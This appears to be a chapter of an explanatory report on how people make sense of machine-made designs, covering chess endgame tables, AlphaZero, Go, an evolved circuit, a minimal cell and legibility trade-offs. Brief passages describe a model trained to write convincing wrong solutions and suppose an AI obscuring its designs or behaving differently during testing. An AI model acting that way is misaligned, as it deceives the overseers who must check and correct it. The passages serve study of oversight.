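People have already attempted small versions of the task in premise 4, making sense of a working system that nobody has ever understood. They have studied flawless chess play calculated by a computer, a circuit produced by an evolutionary search, and a bacterium that biologists had cut down to the genes it needs. They usually learned something useful but rarely everything, and some are still working on it.

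### Chess endings that a computer had solved

By the late 1970s, computers could play some chess endings perfectly. A program listed every arrangement of the few remaining pieces, marked the checkmates, and worked backwards one move at a time until it had the outcome of every position. The resulting table listed the best moves, with no explanation of why they were best.

One such table covered queen against rook. With best play, the side with the queen needs at most 31 moves to capture the rook or give checkmate. Rubery notes in *MARK RUBERY CHESS* that the ending seems easy in tournaments mostly because few defenders know how to make it hard.

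In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. His opponent was Belle, a Bell Laboratories program that defended using a precomputed table of the endgame. The rules gave him 50 moves. According to DavidMMIX's notes in *Browne v Belle*, the first game stopped after 45 moves, when Browne conceded a draw. He prepared for a rematch and won it by capturing the rook on the fiftieth move.

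In the last 16 moves of that game, Browne repeatedly left Belle in zugzwang, where any move would worsen its position. He had found an idea simple enough to remember and reuse. He still took far more moves than perfect play requires, but he only had to win within the move limit.

Two bishops against a knight, an ending with one more piece, was much harder. It has about 121 million positions, roughly 64 times as many as queen against rook. Chess books had taught that the knight's side could hold out in a famous defensive set-up, but in 1983 a database by Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories showed that the bishops win anyway.

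John Roycroft, a leading scholar of chess endings, spent a long time querying this database. It instantly gave him the best move in any position, but he had to work out for himself why that move was best. He divided a sample win into five phases, and the magazine he edited published detailed descriptions of how to win. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports that when researchers tested him, he had achieved "at least partial mastery" but could not master the whole ending.

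Michie and Hayes-Michie then tried the endgame of queen against two bishops. They sent thirteen grandmasters a winning line of 71 moves and asked them to describe its phases. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to use their comments publicly. The researchers thought the problem's complexity had probably awed the other ten, but those grandmasters may just have been too busy for such difficult work.

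The pair hoped that software could eventually find the ideas in such databases and teach them to people. Their laboratory's program CIGOL began with something far simpler, the rule for when a position with two kings and a rook is illegal. A user gave it two examples in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other. The program proposed a new relation, labelled p39, that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. It then prompted the user for a better name, and the user typed "adjacent".

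CIGOL had found a real pattern, but the user could name it only because people already had the concept. If the 71-move win depends on a pattern that no chess player has noticed, someone would have to study p39 for much longer to understand it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Unlike a table of moves, a neural network that plays chess well might contain general ideas. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues nevertheless found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations.

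Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the program for ideas that people didn't already have. Their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes the method, which was roughly this:

1. They compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with one that it had considered and rejected.
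2. The network turns each position into a long list of numbers, $z$. The researchers looked for a list of weights, $v$, made up mostly of zeros, for which the score $v \cdot z$ was higher along the preferred line than along the rejected one.
3. They discarded a $v$ if it added nothing to what human games already contained, or if they couldn't teach it by example to another AI program that lacked the idea.
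4. They chose positions that showed the remaining ideas clearly and made them into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the answer.

Four top grandmasters first solved some of these puzzles without help. They then saw AlphaZero's answers, with the continuations it had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. The preprint gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

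| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. If every puzzle were an independent trial of equal difficulty, luck alone would produce a change this large only a few times in a hundred. But the later puzzles may have been easier, and there was no comparison group that tried them without the lesson. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary.

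In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn into advancing, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around the enemy king. In one continuation, this made it worth giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost the game. Nobody explained this to the grandmaster, who could still say why the provocation was clever after seeing the moves. The grandmaster had scored zero on four puzzles about this idea, and scored two on the next four.

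Another grandmaster didn't learn the idea the researchers tried to teach. It involved seizing space despite having less material and a less protected king, which conflicts with what players learn as beginners. In the final test, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one, which suggests that old habits also kept them from using some of what they had learned.

These results are encouraging for people who think understanding can come later, because a few dozen puzzles were enough for some of the world's best players to learn something new from a machine. However, the researchers had thrown out every idea that another program couldn't learn from examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn. The grandmasters also had a head start because some of AlphaZero's concepts were familiar to them, and people studying a strange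 radio chip might not have that advantage.

### Go after 2016

Go players have been learning from superhuman programs on a much larger scale since 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examines 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a strong program to compare each move with alternatives, generating about 10,000 hypothetical patterns per move.

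Professionals began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more previously unrecorded moves, and those moves became associated with better play. The paper suggests that the programs may have encouraged players to abandon old strategies and explore. Because the paper compares play before and after the programs appeared, other changes in how professionals train could explain part of the improvement.

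Go players can improve without being able to explain their moves. One top player quoted in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* says that learning from AI is less about reasoning through each move than "developing a gut feeling". Another person quoted there says that top players still haven't deduced the general principles behind AI's moves. A reader commenting on *how go players disempower themselves to ai* complains that the programs are so strong that they make worse partners for reviewing a game, and that they don't communicate away from the board.

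After about ten years of daily practice with the programs, professionals are better at choosing moves but have few principles they could write down. This intuition might help an operator notice an AI-written grid program behaving oddly. It would be less useful for rewriting the program, because programmers need to know what each change will do.

### Thompson's tone detector

The first section described an evolutionary search program whose author can't explain the circuit it produced. Thompson (1997) describes a real counterpart in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. He used a rewirable chip, a grid of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can set by loading a string of bits. He wanted a circuit that could tell apart two tones, at 1 and 10 kilohertz, by giving a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other.

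The circuit could use a corner of 10 by 10 cells and no clock. A signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, so very fast parts had to time waves that lasted about 100,000 times as long. Many people thought this was impossible. The search worked as follows:

1. A program made 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each describing one possible circuit.
2. It loaded each circuit onto the real chip, played it five bursts of each tone, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones.
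3. It copied the best circuit unchanged and bred 49 others from the better ones, mixing pairs of strings and changing two or three bits in each on average.
4. It repeated this for 5,000 generations.

Each test took five seconds, so the run lasted two to three weeks. Thompson was busy with another project and spent no time on the run. The best of the first 50 circuits gave a constant voltage. By about generation 4,100, he could see no fault in the best circuit's output.

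To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program freeze their outputs one at a time and unfreeze any cell if the circuit then performed worse. The circuit used only 32 cells. Some of these had no connection that could influence the output, yet freezing one of them badly damaged performance. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

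A human designer would have avoided such effects, because designers normally divide a circuit into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and then treat each part as a simple unit. Thompson's program scored only each circuit's final behaviour on one real chip, so it could use any physical effect that helped.

This made the circuit sensitive to its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range that occurred during the search, but outside that range its output began to flicker. When Thompson moved the design to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. He didn't need to know what had gone wrong to fix it. He let the search continue there, and after 100 more generations it produced a perfect circuit again, which took about seven hours at 250 seconds per generation.

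Thompson and Paul Layzell later studied the circuit more closely, and by 1999 they could explain most of it. They found that it responds to the length of a single pulse, which is 500 millionths of a second for the low tone and 50 millionths for the high one. Every part of the circuit settles into a fixed state less than 20 billionths of a second after a pulse begins. The output is correct within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ends.

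The output therefore depends on how long the pulse lasted, but the two researchers could detect no activity in the circuit during the pulse, even though they measured the power consumption, monitored internal signals, and built a small detector to catch very brief spikes. A simulation of the circuit didn't work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. They guessed that some stray part of the original chip slowly stores or loses electrical charge during the pulse, but couldn't confirm it.

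They found that one part of the circuit then starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and two other parts turn the difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie along the signals' path between these parts, and their effect resembles that of a small change in the signals' timing.

Thompson and Layzell could also assess whether the circuit might suddenly misbehave after months of normal operation. They considered this very unlikely, because every pulse returns the whole circuit to the same state. A fairly brief test could never have shown that such a failure was unlikely. So an incomplete explanation improved one of the four abilities from the first section, predicting what a system will do. But they would still have had to run the search again to get a similar circuit for another chip.

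### Neuroscience's tools on a known processor

Freezing a cell to see what goes wrong resembles a standard method in neuroscience, studying what an animal or patient can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience's methods on a chip that engineers understand at every level. The chip, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles, has about 3,500 transistors. They simulated it running three video games, including *Donkey Kong*.

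"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested neuroscience methods on a simulated chip running three video games. The researchers could record all of the chip's activity and disable any part of it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. When they removed transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped one game but not the other two. Each of these transistors does a small job, such as helping to add two digits, that one game happens to need in a way the others don't, but someone who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that some were specifically for *Donkey Kong*. Other methods also revealed patterns in the chip's activity, but none showed how it processes information.

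*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes the same point with a parable. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that people have hit with hammers, selects those with a faulty display, and finds that they all have a damaged video card. She correctly concludes that the display needs the video card. After many such studies, she knows which part each function needs but still doesn't know how a computer works.

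These failures could mean that the tools are weak or that the problem is hard. Weak tools are the better explanation for this processor, because a good account of the chip already existed and any student of electronics could learn it. Hobbyists had reconstructed its wiring from photographs, and Jonas and Kording's simulation relied on their work. Engineers know that a processor is likely to contain memory, an adder and a unit that decodes instructions, so they can look for each one.

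But engineers know this because people design processors that way. In Thompson's circuit, some parts made sense as ordinary logic, but the timing didn't. If AI designed a chip around an unfamiliar principle, investigators could have complete data and still not know what to look for. They might be in the position of Jonas and Kording's imaginary novice, except that no engineer could tell them the answer.

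### The minimal cell

Biologists have the same difficulty with living cells, which no person designed. In 2016 a team led by Craig Venter announced a bacterium, JCVI-syn3.0, with a smaller genome than any known natural cell that can reproduce on its own. The team hoped to learn what life requires by removing the genes the cell didn't need.

The biologists first tried to design the genome from existing knowledge of what each gene does, but according to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, the resulting cell couldn't live. They then disrupted genes at random in a larger version of the bacterium and observed which disruptions killed it or slowed its growth. Of 901 genes, 432 seemed unnecessary, 240 were clearly essential, and the rest fell in between. They used these results to build a working genome of 473 genes.

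The team had designed a living cell without knowing what many of its parts did. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that they couldn't give a specific function for 149 of the cell's 473 genes, and couldn't assign 79 of those even to a broad category. The cell also grew slowly and often formed long threads. To correct such faults, biologists restored 19 of the removed genes in a later version, described in *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life’s Mechanism*.

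Some of the 149 genes may have been less mysterious than they seemed. *Three overlooked key functional classes for building up minimal synthetic cells* argues that the figure came from comparing the genes' structures with those of known genes, and that an unfamiliar gene can do a familiar job. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, suggest starting with the jobs a cell must get done, as an engineer would. Biologists can list these jobs, identify those with no known gene, and look for candidates among the unexplained genes.

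The number of proteins with no known function has fallen since 2016. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* gives the most recent count, about 15% of the cell's 438 proteins, or about 66. The researchers used computers to predict what about a quarter of these do, which would leave roughly 50. Predictions are weaker evidence than experiments, so biologists probably understand fewer of the proteins well enough to alter them on purpose than these figures suggest.

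### What made understanding easier or harder

The number of parts is a poor guide to how hard something is to understand:

| System | Size | What people achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | about 1.9 million positions | Browne won at the second attempt |
| Two bishops against knight | about 121 million positions | Roycroft partly mastered it |
| Tone detector | 32 working cells | Thompson and Layzell explained most of it in about three years |
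| Home-computer processor | about 3,500 transistors | Its designers understood it fully, but neuroscience's methods didn't recover how it works |
| Minimal cell | 473 genes | Biologists know or have predicted functions for about nine in ten proteins |

The larger chess ending was harder to understand than the smaller one, but people understood a processor with thousands of transistors better than a detector with 32 cells. The processor is what Herbert Simon would call nearly decomposable, so an engineer can study the adder without thinking about the rest. In the detector, even cells that weren't wired to the output could affect the output. An AI-written program of 780,000 lines might therefore be easier to understand than a small program in which every line affects every other, though it would still take much longer to read.

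Familiar parts also made systems easier to understand. Physicists needed months to explain one of the AI-made gravitational-wave detectors, but they could start from what they already knew about mirrors and lasers. Thompson and Layzell made the most progress where the circuit acted like ordinary logic and the least where it depended on some unknown property of the chip.

In most of these cases, people could experiment freely. Roycroft could ask about any position as often as he liked, and Jonas and Kording could destroy their simulated processor thousands of times. Thompson and Layzell had slightly less freedom, because connecting a probe sometimes changed the circuit or stopped it from working. Engineers could experiment freely on a simulated power grid but not on a real one, and Thompson's circuit shows that a simulation may leave out the effect that matters.

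A good teacher probably helps people understand a system faster, but there is little evidence for this. The grandmasters studied well-chosen examples from AlphaZero's games, whereas Roycroft had to decide for himself what to look up in the database. None of these chess and Go programs could explain a move in words. Today's language models can give explanations in words, as one did for the faulty radio-chip designs, but people who had lost control of AI might not trust it to teach them.

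None of these systems had a hostile designer. Belle put up the strongest defense it could, but it had to follow the rules of chess, which stayed the same in both of Browne's games. Thompson's search program optimized only for a good score, and the bacterium didn't evolve to confuse biologists. Even so, standard methods gave misleading results when people used them to study the processor. An AI trying to keep people from understanding its designs could add parts that did nothing, or make a system behave differently during testing.

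None of these people had to hurry, either. Browne had only 50 moves to win, but no emergency forced him to play before he was ready. Thompson and Layzell could stop with the timing still unexplained, and biologists can leave 50 proteins for later because no essential service depends on understanding them. Engineers with a deadline might do better to search for a new design without explaining the old one, as Thompson did when his circuit got worse. His search took about seven hours, while he and Layzell took years to explain most of the circuit. But he still had a search program he trusted, a clear test of success, and a spare corner of the chip to experiment on.

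## What it costs to have AI produce designs people can follow

Thompson's circuit was hard to explain partly because the search scored only the circuit's output. Before a search begins, people could ask for a design they can follow, but they might then have to accept one that works less well or pay for extra work to explain it.

### Michie's human window

A learning program improves when its information becomes more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper or faster to deliver. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI research, added in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982) that users should also be able to understand the information. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) warned that computer systems had to fit the "human window" or become "so complex and opaque that they will be impossible to control". They thought this would merely be frustrating in many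 uses, but could cause a major crisis once computers ran nuclear power stations, military warning systems and financial networks.

A program can be good at something by storing an answer for every case, like the table for queen against rook that opens Michie's essay *Human Window on the World* (1985), or by storing very little and calculating everything afresh, like a chess program that searches millions of positions before each move. Nobody can memorise the table or carry out the search. The window lies between these extremes, in programs that people can follow because they use a modest number of rules and a modest amount of calculation for each.

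A machine with a large memory or a fast processor doesn't need to stay in that middle region, so keeping it there may waste some of its power. Michie and Johnston accepted this. They wrote that engineers had traditionally tried to use machinery as economically as possible, and would have to aim instead to make its workings clear to people.

In 1988 Michie set out three standards for machine learning, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates:

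- A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data.
- A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as written rules.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches people, who then perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

The third standard lets researchers measure whether people can follow a design. It is also demanding, and the AlphaZero experiment with grandmasters doesn't meet it because the experiment had no comparison group.

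### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

In 2018, Stephen Muggleton and his colleagues became the first to demonstrate ultra-strong learning. They gave 43 cognitive science students invented chemical facts, with a hidden rule for which combinations of substances gave off heat. The rule had the same logical structure as the family relation "grandparent".

Of the 43 students in the experiment, 22 first looked for the rule themselves, and only one found it. The 21 who failed averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. Their average rose to 5.24 after they read the rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the same examples. A second group of 21 students saw Metagol's rules without first looking for their own and averaged 4.33, so practice doesn't explain most of the gain.

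Some ideas are apparently hard to find but easy to use once someone states them. The grandparent example was a favourable case, though, because everybody already knows what a grandparent is. In a related experiment with 78 students, those who could name a rule sensibly answered more questions about it correctly. An AI-made design based on an unfamiliar idea might have no such name.

A correct explanation can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands, so that players couldn't rely on childhood practice. A program learned rules for winning, which the researchers turned into words and pictures. Of 58 online volunteers with middling scores on a first test, half saw these explanations while practising and half saw only which moves were right.

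| Position | The program's rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the winning move | None detected |
| Win in two moves | Threaten to complete two lines and leave the opponent no threat | Better play (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Seven linked rules | Worse play (p = 0.005) |

The p-values give the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect. Because there were three kinds of position, a cautious statistician would want a p-value below about 0.017 for each. Only the harm meets that threshold. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses also found no consistent effect, so these figures are a poor guide to how often explanations help.

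Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation has to be short enough to learn, and that using it has to take less effort than working out the answer directly. Together, these limits form a small-scale version of Michie's window. The one-move rule saved no effort, and the three-move rule was too long. People seem to have learned only part of the three-move rule, since the online volunteers rarely described more than one or two of its conditions in their written answers.

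If seven linked rules are too many for a brief lesson about noughts and crosses, engineers can't learn a grid program from a complete list of its rules. Ai and colleagues suggest teaching people small subgoals first and building on them, which would take longer. Better wording may not be enough. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that explanations written by large language models aren't yet sufficient to teach people an active learning strategy, a method for choosing which question to ask next.

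### Readable designs that also worked better

Google's rule for assigning jobs to computers, mentioned earlier, lost no performance by being one people can follow. Each job needs both processor capacity and memory, so a machine that runs out of memory can't take new jobs even if most of its processors are idle.

In 2025 Google DeepMind described how its system AlphaEvolve had found a better rule. AlphaEvolve has language models write and rewrite programs, and keeps the ones that score well. Suppose a job would take a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction $m$ of its free memory. The rule gives the machine a score of

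$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and prefers machines with higher scores.

For example, a job might need 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so $c$ and $m$ are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 20 processors but only 10 gigabytes free, so $c$ is 0.1, $m$ is 0.8 and the score is about −9. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher. Running it on the second would have left 18 processors free but only 2 gigabytes of memory for them to use.

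An engineer can see from the formula why the rule works. Its last two terms are smallest when $c$ and $m$ are equal, so the rule avoids using up one resource while leaving some of the other unusable. If Google began to run out of another resource, such as network capacity, the engineer would have a good idea of what term to add.

Google reported that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google had also tried a neural network that learned the task by trial and error, but chose the rule, a short program, because it performed better and engineers could inspect it, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it more easily.

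Google gave up no performance to get a readable rule, for two reasons. AlphaEvolve searched only among programs, so every candidate was in a form that engineers could read. The problem also had a good short answer, which nobody could have known beforehand. If a complicated network had recovered 0.9% of Google's computing capacity, compared with the rule's 0.7%, choosing the readable rule would have meant giving up the equivalent of 2,000 machines in every million.

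Penalizing complexity sometimes leads a search to produce a more orderly design. In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson published an experiment in which small neural networks were evolved to detect whether certain patterns appeared in both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel input. Networks scored only on their answers came out tangled, but when the search also applied a small penalty for connections, many networks developed a separate part for each half, which made them nearly decomposable in Herbert Simon's sense.

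The orderly networks performed at least as well as the tangled ones and evolved faster when the researchers changed the task, which is encouraging for anyone who might need to redesign an AI-made system. But the task was tiny and divided naturally into halves, and a search can only penalize connections that it can count. A penalty on wiring wouldn't have removed the influences in Thompson's tone detector that didn't travel through wires. Testing every candidate on three different chips might have discouraged those influences, but it would have tripled the length of his search if he had used one chip at a time.

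Mario Krenn's group, which worked on the gravitational-wave detectors, has tried asking AI for something more general than a single design. Physicists use lasers, crystals and detectors to put particles of light into particular quantum states. A computer can search for an experiment that produces one such state, but a similar state with more particles requires another search, and neither result reveals the general pattern. The group therefore trained a language model to write a short program that lays out the experiment for any number of particles:

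1. The physicists generated many random programs of this kind and calculated which states the first three experiments from each would produce.
2. They trained the model to work backwards from the three states to the program.
3. They gave it states they were interested in, collected many suggested programs, and tested whether each also worked for larger numbers of particles.

The model found a correct program for some families of states, including some for which physicists had known no general design, but not for others. A physicist can read a successful program, see how the experiment grows from one size to the next, and build a larger one without another search. Most of the effort therefore goes into training the model at the start. But this works only where the designs in a family share a pattern.

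### Accuracy given up for checkable work

In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI measured a trade-off between correctness and legibility in language models trained to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the written solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

The researchers then used what they call a prover-verifier game:

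1. A smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. The stronger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for wrong ones that did.
3. The verifier trained again on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the game went on for several rounds.

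The verifier became harder to fool, and people who had taken no part in the training became better at judging the helpful solutions. But the model was less accurate than one trained only for correct answers. In one comparison, it kept about half of the accuracy gain, and its solutions remained almost as easy to check as the original model's. The researchers call the shortfall in accuracy a "legibility tax".

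People also became worse at spotting the errors in sneaky solutions, which means the training taught the model to write wrong solutions that look right. That skill would be dangerous in an AI that people no longer trusted.

The experiment also relied on problems with known answers. Nobody knows the best way to run a power grid, so engineers would have to score the prover's designs by simulation or some other test.

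A later proposal avoids much of the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One is trained only to get the right answer, and the other rewrites its solution in a form that a weaker checker can follow, without changing the answer. However, the rewritten solution may not describe how the first model reached its answer. This hardly matters for a mathematical proof, because the new version can be checked on its own. But engineers repairing a controller need an account of the controller that is actually running.

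### Keeping the explanation beside the design

Some researchers would leave the working system as complicated as it needs to be and build the explanation separately. *Machine Intelligibility and the Duality Principle* (1996) recommended two layers for software that deals with people. The lower layer does the work, and the upper layer holds statements of knowledge that people can question while the program runs. Carter's idea of separate AI systems that explain scientific findings is similar.

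*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) proposes that engineers decide before building a system who needs to understand it, which parts, how deeply, and for what purpose. They would also set a budget and a test for that understanding. For example, the test might require an operator to interpret an unfamiliar reading using approved records, identify which limit it affects, and justify calling in a specialist.

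Engineers could pair a complex production system with a simpler model, compare their predictions, and list the conditions in which the simpler model is unreliable. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this requires building and testing a second model and updating it whenever the production system changes. They also acknowledge that people may mistake a convenient simplification for the real cause. They prefer a production system that people can interpret directly, if one can do the job.

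A simplified model of an AI-written grid program would help people predict and restrict the program, as long as conditions stayed within the range where the model was tested. It would be much less useful for repairs, because a fault might lie in the details the model leaves out. If storms are rare, even a model that agreed with the program 99% of the time could be wrong about what the program does in most storms.

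Zhu and colleagues also suggest that people learn alongside the AI instead of making it wait. If an AI repairs an online service, the repair can go into use once it has passed its checks, while an engineer reconstructs the fault in a separate copy. This slows the work only a little, but they point out that production work can delay the learning indefinitely. They want someone to be responsible for the learning, with a checkpoint before the next decision that depends on it. Without checkpoints, the engineers could fall behind as fast as in the backlog calculation.

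In one of the two imagined cases, a battery material performs acceptably in every test, but two theories of how it degrades both fit the records. Scientists might run an extra experiment only to learn which theory is right, even though the result wouldn't improve the battery. If the battery later had to work in damp conditions, engineers could use the right theory to judge whether to worry. Nobody has yet measured whether the approach works.

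### Who would pay

Competition could undermine all this. A company that accepts designs nobody can follow may sell a faster or cheaper product, and sell it sooner. Its rivals then have to do the same or lose customers. Countries face similar pressure, as in Christiano's story, where none would shut down its factories alone. Horvitz and West say that people will keep AI understandable only through sustained effort, and competition makes that harder.

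Some buyers have their own reasons to pay, because they will have to maintain what they buy. Suppose a legible grid controller costs $1 million a year more than an opaque one. Each year there is a 1 in 20 chance of a serious fault, which would cost $30 million more to deal with if nobody understood the controller. The expected saving from the legible one is then

$$\frac{1}{20} \times \$30 \text{ million} = \$1.5 \text{ million a year},$$

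so it is worth the price. But households and shops bear much of the cost of a blackout. If the grid company's own share is only $10 million, it expects to save $500,000 a year and will buy the opaque controller.

Google was in the better position because it owns the data centres, employs the engineers who debug them, and loses money when they fail. Buyers like that may insist on designs people can follow even if no law requires it. They would still need to distinguish such designs from ones that merely come with tidy documents, perhaps with audits like those Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI companies.

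Where the damage falls mainly on other people, regulators can require every supplier to produce designs people can follow, so that none gains by skipping the work. Aviation already does this to some extent. The standard that regulators accept for airliner software calls for developers to trace code to written requirements and remove code that serves none. The European Union's AI Act will require providers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. That requirement could cover an AI that runs a power grid, but not necessarily a fixed chip or an ordinary program that AI designed.

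Regulation works least well when countries are competing with each other. A government can require that people be able to understand the controllers on its own grid, and foreign companies that want to sell there have to comply. It has less power over a rival country's weapons or research, and it may exempt its own weapons and research for fear of falling behind.

People also give up less performance if they demand legibility only where they need it. Suppose a legible version of any code takes 25% longer to run. If only the parts that account for a tenth of the running time must be legible, the whole program takes just 2.5% longer. A competitor that skipped the requirement would then gain much less. Engineers would have to choose the right parts and keep the rest of the program from interfering with them, or they would need to follow the rest too.

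On a power grid, the parts that most obviously need a design people can follow are those that enforce safety limits and those that determine who is disconnected in a shortage. The part that fine-tunes the supply could remain opaque if a simple, separate program checked each command before it was carried out, as the local system did for Google's cooling. Engineers would have to understand the checking program thoroughly and make sure no harmful command could bypass it.
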